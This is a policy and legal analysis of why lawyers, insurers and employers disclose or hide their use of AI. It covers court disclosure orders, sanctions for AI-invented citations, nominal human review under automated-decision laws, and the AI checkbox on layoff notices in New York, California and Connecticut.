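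Courts disagree about whether rules requiring lawyers to disclose AI use are useful. Denning, in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*, quotes a policy that lawyers should not have to disclose AI use in their pleadings because they are already accountable for the final product. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew his order after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome. The rules can also be unclear. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that many orders confuse AI in general with generative AI, leaving lawyers unsure whether an ordinary search engine counts.

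The best evidence on compliance with disclosure rules comes from Canada. The Federal Court's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) requires a declaration in the first paragraph of any document prepared for litigation that contains AI-generated content. Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* reports that the court also promised not to draw negative inferences from a declaration. Yet National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* quotes Chief Justice Paul Crampton as saying that only "three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 (at most about one in 7,000) contained a declaration.

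Crampton suggested that lawyers were not using AI, did not know about the rule or were deliberately ignoring it. He told Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*, that more than half the people at legal conferences raise their hands when asked whether they use AI, which makes the first explanation harder to believe. Many may use it only for research or email, which the notice doesn't cover. But even if only 1% of the 28,000 filings contained AI-generated text, about 99% of the lawyers and litigants who should have declared it did not, since there were only four declarations. The figures cannot show how many knew about the rule.

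Disclosing AI use puts a lawyer at a disadvantage even if the judge promises to draw no negative inference from it. Crampton explained that the declaration lets the other side examine the citations and evidence more closely. Disclosure therefore invites an opponent to search for mistakes, and a lawyer who has checked every citation is very unlikely to get caught if they stay silent.

### Sanctions for invented citations

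Judges usually discover undeclared AI use because a brief cites a case that does not exist. American lawyers who sign a brief certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law, so judges can sanction them for citing an invented case even where no rule requires them to disclose AI use. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about invented citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at about 712 in December 2025. By October 12, 2026, it had reached 2,184, according to Vaquill, a legal data company.

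In Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers. Only 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. The entries are cases in which AI invented something and a judge noticed. Charlotin states that the database does not track all use of AI in court filings, so it contains almost no information about lawyers who used AI accurately and did not disclose it.

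Lawyers who are slow to admit AI use after a judge asks tend to fare worse. In 2026, two federal appeals courts quoted by Vaquill said lawyers might have received lighter sanctions if they had been more open. In one of those cases, *Lnu v. Blanche*, the lawyers had to pay $2,500 each and could not practice before the court for six months.

When ordered to produce four suspicious cases, Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, filed 1,395 pages of other case law. Wilson did not admit using AI until the judge asked at a hearing, and received a $7,500 penalty. In November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court suspended Wilson indefinitely for this dishonesty and for serious failures toward other clients, as Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports.

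Canada's Federal Court has been more lenient. In *Hussein v. Canada*, a lawyer did not reveal his reliance on AI until the judge had issued four directions. She said this "amounts to an attempt to mislead the Court", according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*, and ordered him to pay $100. Crampton called the order a signal and threatened higher costs and contempt proceedings.

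In the break-even model, S is substantial for a lawyer who hides AI use after a judge has found a fake citation. But p, the chance of exposure, is close to zero for a lawyer whose citations are all real. The sanctions therefore encourage lawyers to check AI's work and to confess quickly if they get caught, but do little to encourage them to disclose AI use from the start.

### Prompts and logs as evidence

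A party can refuse to hand over its prompts and AI logs in discovery if attorney-client privilege protects them. In the United States, this privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. A separate rule protects "work product", meaning material that a party or its lawyer prepares for a lawsuit.

Two federal courts applied these rules to AI in February 2026 and reached different results. In *United States v. Heppner*, a judge in New York held that neither rule protected documents that a man facing fraud charges had created with Claude and then shared with his lawyers. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, its privacy terms did not promise confidentiality, and the man's lawyers had not told him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a plaintiff without a lawyer to hand over her ChatGPT material.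 He treated the material as work product and said that using a software tool was not the same as revealing one's thoughts to an opponent.

The two decisions concern people preparing for litigation. An engineer's or radiologist's everyday prompts have a weaker claim to protection, because they usually have nothing to do with legal advice or an expected lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to delete them quickly. Routine deletion is generally lawful if the company does not yet expect a lawsuit and no statute, contract or court order requires it to keep the records.

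Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a party lost electronic records by failing to take reasonable steps to keep them, and nobody can restore or replace them. For a careless loss, the court may do only what is needed to repair the harm to the other side. If the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavorable, or decide the case against that party.

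The rule makes it risky to delete logs after a complaint arrives, but not to adopt a 30-day deletion policy years earlier. Some tribunals go further and hold it against a party if it fails to produce evidence it should have produced. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers assumed the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted the passenger's figure.

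A company may also lose a useful defense by deleting its logs. The mock-juror experiments suggest that evidence that the AI agreed, or that a second person reviewed the work, can reduce blame. How long a company chooses to keep logs depends partly on how confident it is in its checking, so the companies that check least have the most to gain from short retention periods.

### Insurance exclusions

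Liability insurance can create a stronger incentive to understate AI's role, because a policy may cover a human error but exclude the same error if AI was involved. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, effective January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies, which applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI.

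Suppose an accounting firm sends a client a wrong figure that costs the client $2 million. The firm's insurer pays if an employee mistyped the figure, but if an AI system produced it and the policy has a broad AI exclusion, the firm may have to pay the whole amount itself. Showing that AI did only a tenth of the work does not help under such an exclusion, so the firm has a reason to deny that AI contributed at all.

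The insurer has the opposite interest and can investigate before it pays. A firm that lies about a claim risks losing its cover and being accused of fraud, and a false answer about AI on the original application may let the insurer cancel the policy. The client's lawyer may also prefer not to mention AI, since an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay, so the insurer may be the only party that wants to find out what the software did. AI exclusions are optional and recent, and their effect on how firms describe mistakes is unknown.

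### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, will make it harder for manufacturers to benefit from withholding evidence. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. A manufacturer is liable for a dangerous fault in its program whether an engineer or an AI system wrote the code, so saying that an engineer wrote it is no defense.

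Once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can take steps to protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, for example by refusing to hand over its logs, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

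Unlike the harshest American sanctions for lost records, this presumption does not require proof of intent to deprive the other side of evidence. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the manufacturer has, so a company that never recorded what its AI system did is not withholding anything. A separate provision partly closes this gap by requiring the court to presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

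The directive would not have helped the Australian government against Deloitte. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but does not cover purely financial losses or the contents of a consultant's report. The European Commission had proposed similar disclosure powers for negligence claims involving AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. For most professional services, national rules on evidence therefore still determine how much a firm must reveal.

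Member states have to write the directive into national law by December 9. If a country is late, a claimant there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after that date. It will therefore probably be years before the first judgments show whether the presumption leads companies to hand over their AI logs.

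## Rules that apply only when software makes the decision

In 2018 Amazon's lawyer wrote to the National Labor Relations Board to explain why the company had fired a warehouse worker in Baltimore, who alleged retaliation for legally protected activity. The letter said that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors. After the letter became public a year later, Amazon denied that it fired people automatically and said that supervisors could override the system, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

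Both accounts could be true, since supervisors may have a power they rarely use. The first helps an employer accused of acting on a grudge, and the second helps an employer accused of letting software fire people.

A rule that applies only to automated decisions gives organizations another legal reason to say that a person decided. Suppose an employer has to notify workers only when software alone decides to fire them. The employer can keep the software, have a manager approve each dismissal and say that the manager decided. The researcher Ben Wagner calls this arrangement "quasi-automation" when the manager approves everything without thinking. Nobody has to make a false statement, and the paperwork can look the same as after a careful review.

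### The words that trigger a duty

How much human involvement an organization has to claim depends on the wording of the rule.

| Rule | Trigger words | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | In force since 2018 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | In force, with enforcement since July 2023 |
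| California's privacy rules | "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" | Businesses must comply by January 1, 2027 |
| California's SB 947, on discipline and firing | "solely" and "primarily relies" | Applies from July 1, 2027 |
| Colorado's 2026 law | "materially influence" | Applies from January 1, 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. An organization may make such a decision this way only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. Taken literally, "solely" would let an organization avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidance, under which human review counts only if it is more than a token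 gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 but kept "solely".

California's privacy agency included a similar test in its rules, which require businesses to notify people of automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and often to let them opt out. A business is exempt if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyzes it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The business is the first to judge whether its reviewers meet this test. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the agency dropped that category in 2025.

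California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, forbids employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that "primarily relies" on software must have a person corroborate the result. The employer must also tell the worker that it relied primarily on software and offer a description of the worker's data, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Newsom signed SB 947 along with three other laws on AI at work, including one on layoff notices, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

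An employer that does not rely "primarily" on software does not have to provide the corroboration or the notice, so it has a reason to describe a productivity score as one factor among several. An earlier version of the bill set a lower threshold, requiring an independent investigation whenever an employer used software "to assist" in such a decision, according to a California Legislature analysis. In February, Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) described a version that also let workers sue. Under the final law, only public officials can enforce these duties, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

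Colorado has also changed which software its AI law covers. Its 2024 AI Act covered software that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, which meant any AI output that assisted in the decision and could alter its outcome. Adding a human sign-off would therefore have done little to help a business avoid the Act. After businesses objected, the legislature postponed the Act, then replaced it in May 2026 before its duties took effect. The new law covers software that businesses use to "materially influence" such decisions, which leaves room to argue about how much influence is material.

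### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City has more experience with rules of this kind than any other American city. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

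The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial groups. If it selects 48% of men and 47% of women, the impact ratio for women is 47/48, or about 0.98. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's 2023 rule, a tool does this if the employer considers only its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that uses software to reject résumés at the first stage is therefore covered even if people make the final choice.

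Suppose an employer gives a software score a weight of 34%, and an interview and a work sample 33% each, so the law applies. If the employer moves one percentage point from the score to the interview, hardly any candidate would get a different result, but the law no longer applies, as long as the employer never uses the score to overrule anything. Outsiders cannot see the weights. An interviewer who has already read the score may judge the interview more favorably because of it, which would give the score more influence than its official weight.

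*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what employers posted in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask about anything the students had missed. They counted 18 employers with a posted audit and 13 with a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covered the period up to November 2024 and found 116 audits.

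The Cornell sample came mainly from companies that hire the university's graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. Because the students did not submit applications, they also could not see notices that employers send directly to applicants.

A missing notice does not show that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the city's definition. Some employers may not know about the law or may still be looking for an auditor. Others may have kept an audit private, emailed the notice or posted it where students could not find it. The study's term for this is "null compliance", because outsiders can confirm compliance but not noncompliance. The share of covered employers that had posted an audit would be almost 90% if only 16 of the 267 used covered tools, but less than 10% if 160 did.

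Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, although some of these may not have used automated hiring tools at all. One said it used hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Some employers' websites said they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt them, because the rule also covers tools that carry the most weight in a decision. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

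Employers have a further reason to say nothing if an audit goes badly. A discrimination lawsuit that uses the published figures as evidence could cost much more than a $1,500 fine for every day of the year, which comes to $547,500. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

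### What the state audit found

The city agency responsible for the law was poorly placed to tell which employers had a good reason for posting nothing. Vilda Vera Mayuga, its commissioner at the time, told a city council committee in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI and had received no new resources when the city passed the law. She also said it had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

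The low number of complaints was weak evidence that employers were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. Auditors had called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

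The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified all 32 as having posted audits, so an employer that called its tool advisory and posted nothing avoided this review.

Timko and Schmidt report that the agency fully accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Its approach may have changed since then. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, took over the agency in 2026 with more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools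 before the agency contacts them.

### How European courts treat nominal review

European courts have been more willing to question a company's account of who decided. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

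In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer loan if the score is too low. The Court of Justice was concerned that the applicant would otherwise be unable to get an explanation, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, the credit agency that calculated it, would not have to.

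The ruling makes it less useful for a bank to call a score advisory, because the score's influence on the decision matters more than who signs the refusal. An applicant may still struggle to prove that influence without seeing the bank's records. In 2025 the same court limited the trade-secret defense in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A company that invokes secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

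Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola took the question of nominal review to court in Amsterdam. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. In March 2021 a district court accepted Uber's claim that employees on a specialist team had made the decisions, so Article 22 did not apply. The appeal court disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown its reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, and concluded that their involvement was little more than a "purely symbolic act".

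In the Ola case, the district court held that automatic deductions from drivers' pay were automated decisions. The appeal court also required Ola to explain how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers.

Uber needed evidence that its reviewers had done something meaningful, so thin records hurt its case, although they can protect a patent owner. In October 2023, the district court also found that Uber had still not given drivers enough information and owed €584,000 in penalties for the delay. But the drivers had to spend about three years in court to get that ruling, which few people who lose a job or a loan would do.

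### Whether a human sign-off changes outcomes

Even a qualified reviewer may accept almost everything the software recommends. From 2014, job centers in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Staff could change a person's category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties group, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases.

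That figure could mean that reviewers were rubber-stamping the software's decisions or that the software was usually right. If the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases and reviewers catch a share *c* of those mistakes, they will change about *e* × *c* of the results. Reviewers would change 0.58% of results if the software were wrong in 0.58% of cases and they caught every mistake, or if it were wrong in 10% of cases and they caught about 6% of the mistakes.

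Experiments can distinguish these possibilities because the researchers know which recommendations are bad. In a 2025 study, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with advice from a simulated AI system. People given no advice or unbiased advice chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favored one race, participants favored the same candidates up to 90% of the time. The participants were not making real hires, so they may have been less careful than a recruiter.

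Expertise reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested classifications that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced radiologists. Time pressure probably makes the problem worse. SmarterArticles cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey which found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once. A manager who has to approve 40 warnings during a shift is in that position.

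The best evidence that review can work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault gave them incorrect risk scores in some cases. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had their own information, including what the caller had told them.

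This difference matters for SB 947 because, according to CDF Labor Law, a reviewer may corroborate the software's output with either the data that produced it or other relevant information. Suppose a system flags a warehouse worker for a warning because the worker's scanner was idle for two hours, but the scanner was broken. A manager who checks only the scanner log will find two idle hours and approve the warning. The manager would have to ask the worker or look somewhere else to learn that the scanner was broken.

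### The case for thresholds

Rules without a threshold have drawbacks too. Newsom vetoed an earlier version of California's law in October 2025, complaining that it imposed notification duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive. If every use of software required a notice, applicants would be notified about scheduling programs as well as software that rejects them, and many would probably stop reading the notices. New York City's law avoids some of this by excluding spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets.

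Connecticut's 2026 law imposes a broader duty. According to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), companies must tell applicants when they use AI in hiring or other employment decisions. If any use of AI triggers the duty, a company gains little by adding a human sign-off or adjusting the weight of a score.

A threshold can also reward employers for reviewing decisions properly, since real review lets them avoid the other duties. Suppose that complying with an automated-decision rule costs an employer 50, real review costs 30 and nominal review costs 2. An employer caught using nominal review must then comply and pay a penalty of 20. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, nominal review costs 2 + 70*p* on average. Real review is the cheapest choice if *p* is above 0.4, and the threshold then produces the careful human decisions its supporters want.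 If *p* is below 0.4, nominal review is cheapest.

These numbers are invented, but New York City's *p* was probably far below 0.4 for an employer that posted nothing, because the agency reviewed companies that had already posted audits online and most test complaints never reached it. Whether California does better will depend on how often officials ask employers for evidence of what a reviewer checked. A worker whose employer denies relying primarily on software will not receive the notice that might have prompted a complaint.

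## Layoff notices and labor agreements

Suppose a bank gives its analysts an AI system, finds that it needs a third fewer analysts, and lets managers choose whom to dismiss. Rules on automated decisions would probably not apply, because the software made no decision about any particular person. A few states, however, ask employers whether technology caused the layoff.

### New York's checkbox

In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask employers to disclose AI-related layoffs. Its Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to announce mass layoffs in advance, usually by 90 days. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, explain that the Act covers private businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state. These businesses must send a WARN notice if, for example, they close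 a site where 25 or more people lose their jobs, or if they lay off 25 or more full-time workers who make up at least 33% of the staff at a site. The 33% condition does not apply to layoffs of 250 or more workers.

The state's form for these notices now has a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the job cuts. According to Entrepreneur, an employer that ticks it then names the technology responsible, such as AI or robots, in a second menu. Gutstein and Uddin describe the question as mandatory but noted in August 2025 that the state had not given definitive guidance on what counts as AI.

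By February 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices, covering nearly 28,300 workers, from 162 employers, none of which had ticked the box, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) notes that the employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI tools. The count was still zero in May, when the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth reviewed it in National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). In December 2026 Giella also knew of no positive answer, although that statement may cover only the first year.

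### Job cuts that companies blame on AI in public

Companies are much more willing to mention AI in their announcements. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month. Giella reports that employers attributed 142,393 of these cuts, or 21%, to AI from January to November 2026. They attributed 54,694 to it in the same months of 2025.

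Challenger's count does not necessarily contradict New York's zero, because it covers the whole country and a later period. In the first 11 months of 2025, which overlap more with New York's first year, AI accounted for less than 5% of announced cuts. If that share applied to the 28,300 workers in New York's notices, about 1,300 would have lost their jobs to AI. At 21%, the number would be nearly 6,000.

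Challenger also counts plans, some of which may never lead to a WARN notice. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) mentions Procter & Gamble's plan to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio, where the company is based, led all states that month with 15,790 cuts. A company can carry out part of such a plan abroad or by not replacing retirees, and neither would show up on a New York form.

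The results also depend on whether a tracker counts layoff events or jobs. SkillSyncer, another layoff tracker, had recorded 267 layoff events in 2026 by July 1 and found that AI or automation was cited as a contributing cause in 56% of them. Challenger counts jobs, and its share through July was about 24%.

New York's data and Challenger's both rely on employers to state the cause of job cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) stresses that Challenger's figure reflects the reasons companies give and is not an independent measure. Companies write announcements for investors and the press in their own words, whereas New York requires them to answer a fixed question on an official form.

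### Why nobody ticked the box

If each of the 162 employers had a 5% chance of having an AI-related layoff and all of them answered honestly, about eight would have ticked the box, and the chance that none did would be 0.95^162, or roughly 1 in 4,000. If the true rate were 1%, the chance would be 0.99^162, or about 1 in 5. New York's count of zero is therefore hard to reconcile with a 5% rate but compatible with a 1% rate. Challenger's 5% is a share of jobs, and the share of employers would be lower if a few very large companies made most of those cuts.

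Some evidence suggests that direct replacement is rare. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that mass replacement of workers by AI was not visible in the labor data. In a Gallup poll published in June 2026, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the primary reason. Gallup cautioned that this may understate AI's indirect effect, because AI can enable a wider reorganization that the employer never describes as AI-driven.

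O'Bannon (2026), in *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role*, reports that about half of surveyed laid-off workers suspected AI had played some role in their layoffs. Workers often can't know why they lost their jobs, so this is weak evidence about causes. But the gap between 1% and 53% suggests that employers' answers to New York's question could depend heavily on whether they take it to mean the main reason or any reason.

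The state has not said which reading is right. Hunton's lawyers think employers may be unsure whether technology has to be the sole cause, and whether their use of AI counts as "technological innovation or automation". At the bank described at the start of this section, the finance department cuts the analysts' budget because it expects AI to save time, and the managers then dismiss people to meet the budget. The bank could tick "economic" in good faith.

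Companies may also publicly blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A chief executive who hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient. Oracle's workforce fell by about 21,000 in a year, and its June 2026 annual report said that AI adoption "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". That statement would be true whether AI had eliminated 200 of those jobs or 20,000. Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, was more direct, attributing to AI a cut from about 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000.

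The clearest sign of concealment would be a company telling investors that AI had caused a layoff but leaving the AI box blank on the notice for that layoff. Nobody appears to have published such a case. Amazon comes close, but the evidence is ambiguous. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that AI would shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. After Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts that October, Jassy said they were "not even really AI-driven". If that was accurate, Amazon was right to leave the box blank.

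Companies could have answered honestly and still produced the first year's zero if they read the question narrowly and AI directly replaced few workers. That explanation would be less convincing for a second year of zeros, because companies blamed AI for a much larger share of their cuts in 2026.

### What an honest answer could cost

An employer risks very little by leaving the box blank. New York can fine a business $500 a day for failing to file a WARN notice, and the business may also owe its workers up to 60 days of back pay and benefits. But the legislature never added the technology question to the WARN Act, so it is doubtful that these penalties apply to a notice that is complete except for the box. Knowingly filing a false document with a state office is a crime in New York, though a prosecutor would have to prove that the employer knew automation was a reason. In the break-even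 model, both the sanction and the chance of exposure are close to zero, so even a small disadvantage to ticking the box is enough to discourage it.

One deterrent is bad publicity. Sarah Rodehorst, whose company sells software for managing layoffs, told Bloomberg that there is "real reputational risk" in explicitly attributing a layoff to AI, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Because so many employers have left the AI box on New York's notice blank, the first to tick it would probably make national news.

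Employers also have reason to expect that lawmakers will attach further duties to reporting that AI caused layoffs. When Governor Kathy Hochul proposed asking employers about this in January 2025, she planned to require those whose layoffs resulted from AI to give the affected workers access to training and support, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. Clark and Foreman noted at the time, in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*, that she had not explained how the state would use the data.

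A New York bill described by Hunton's lawyers would go much further, giving workers displaced by AI a 90-day transition period with pay or retraining and fining employers up to $10,000 a day for willful violations. Another bill originally included a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI. Each ticked box adds to the statistics that supporters of such laws would cite, so employers as a group have a reason to keep the number low, even though these proposals would not penalize a company for a box it ticked in 2025.

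Discrimination claims are a less obvious risk. If the jobs that AI replaced belonged mostly to people over 40, their lawyer can use the ticked box to ask how the company chose which jobs to automate and whether software also chose whom to lay off. Ticking the box isn't an admission of discrimination, and federal law lets an employer defend a layoff that disproportionately harms older workers if the decision was based on a reasonable factor other than age. But a company's lawyers may still advise against volunteering the information.

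### California and Connecticut

California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, requires more detail than New York's checkbox. It applies to workplaces with at least 75 people when an employer lays off 50 or more within 30 days, closes the site or moves it far away. If AI or other automated technology caused the job losses "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of its WARN notice. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) also requires the employer to list how many jobs it is automating, which tasks those workers did and what type of system will do them. The state will publish summaries of these notices.

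These details make a false account easier to spot, since a dismissed claims processor knows the listed tasks and may hear from former colleagues whether software now does them. But an employer that considers AI's part less than substantial provides none of them. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that the law leaves the existing penalties unchanged. They include up to $500 a day for failing to give notice. It is unclear how courts would treat an employer that gave notice on time but left out AI.

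Earlier versions of SB 951 would have given employers a much stronger reason to avoid naming AI. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) describes the changes. One version required 90 days' notice before AI displaced workers, instead of the usual 60, and gave those workers the first chance at other jobs in the company. Several versions required employers to tell the state when AI led them to stop hiring for a particular job. The final law replaced that duty with a state study, due by January 2028, of how AI affects hiring. Displaced workers lost these protections, but a company that truthfully names AI now faces little more than extra paperwork and publicity.

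SB 951 should apply from January 1, 2027 under California's usual rule, because its text sets no special date. Giella gives the starting date as July 2027, which is when the state's separate law on AI firings takes effect.

Giella reports that a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 requires employers' WARN notices to address whether the job losses are connected to AI or another technological change. "Connected to" sounds broader than California's "substantial part", but enforcement looks weaker because Connecticut has no general WARN act of its own and relies on the federal one. Workers enforce the federal act mainly by suing for back pay when they get too little notice, and the act does not require employers to say whether AI caused a layoff.

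### Annual reports to the government

Layoff notices don't cover jobs that disappear when a company stops replacing people who leave. New York's legislature tried to track these losses in June 2026 by passing the AI Labor Information Act, 38 to 22 in the Senate and 105 to 35 in the Assembly, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill would require businesses with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded companies doing business in the state, to report every year on AI's effect on their staff.

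New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would require companies to estimate how many employees they displaced, how many they hired and how many vacancies they left unfilled "due in full or in part" to AI. A company could no longer leave out AI because the economy had also played a role. An honest answer would also attract less attention, since every covered business would have to file and the state's annual report would present aggregate data. But while the bill would fine companies up to $500 a day for failing to report, it sets no separate penalty for an estimate that is too low.

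Critics doubt that companies can produce meaningful numbers. George Borrello, a senator who voted against the bill, asked whether it would count if he used ChatGPT for marketing instead of hiring someone. In National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that most AI tools make workers more productive rather than replacing them directly. If ten clerks with AI can do the work of twelve, and two clerks leave during a slow year, the employer could defend an estimate of zero, one or two jobs lost to AI. Companies that want to appear less automated can report the lowest figure without lying. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, suggests working with AI companies to get more timely information on how businesses use their systems.

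Unions joined the bill's sponsors in late August to ask Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) says she had not yet decided in early September, and no signature or veto appears to have been reported since. She has until the end of the year, and the first reports would be due on March 1, 2027.

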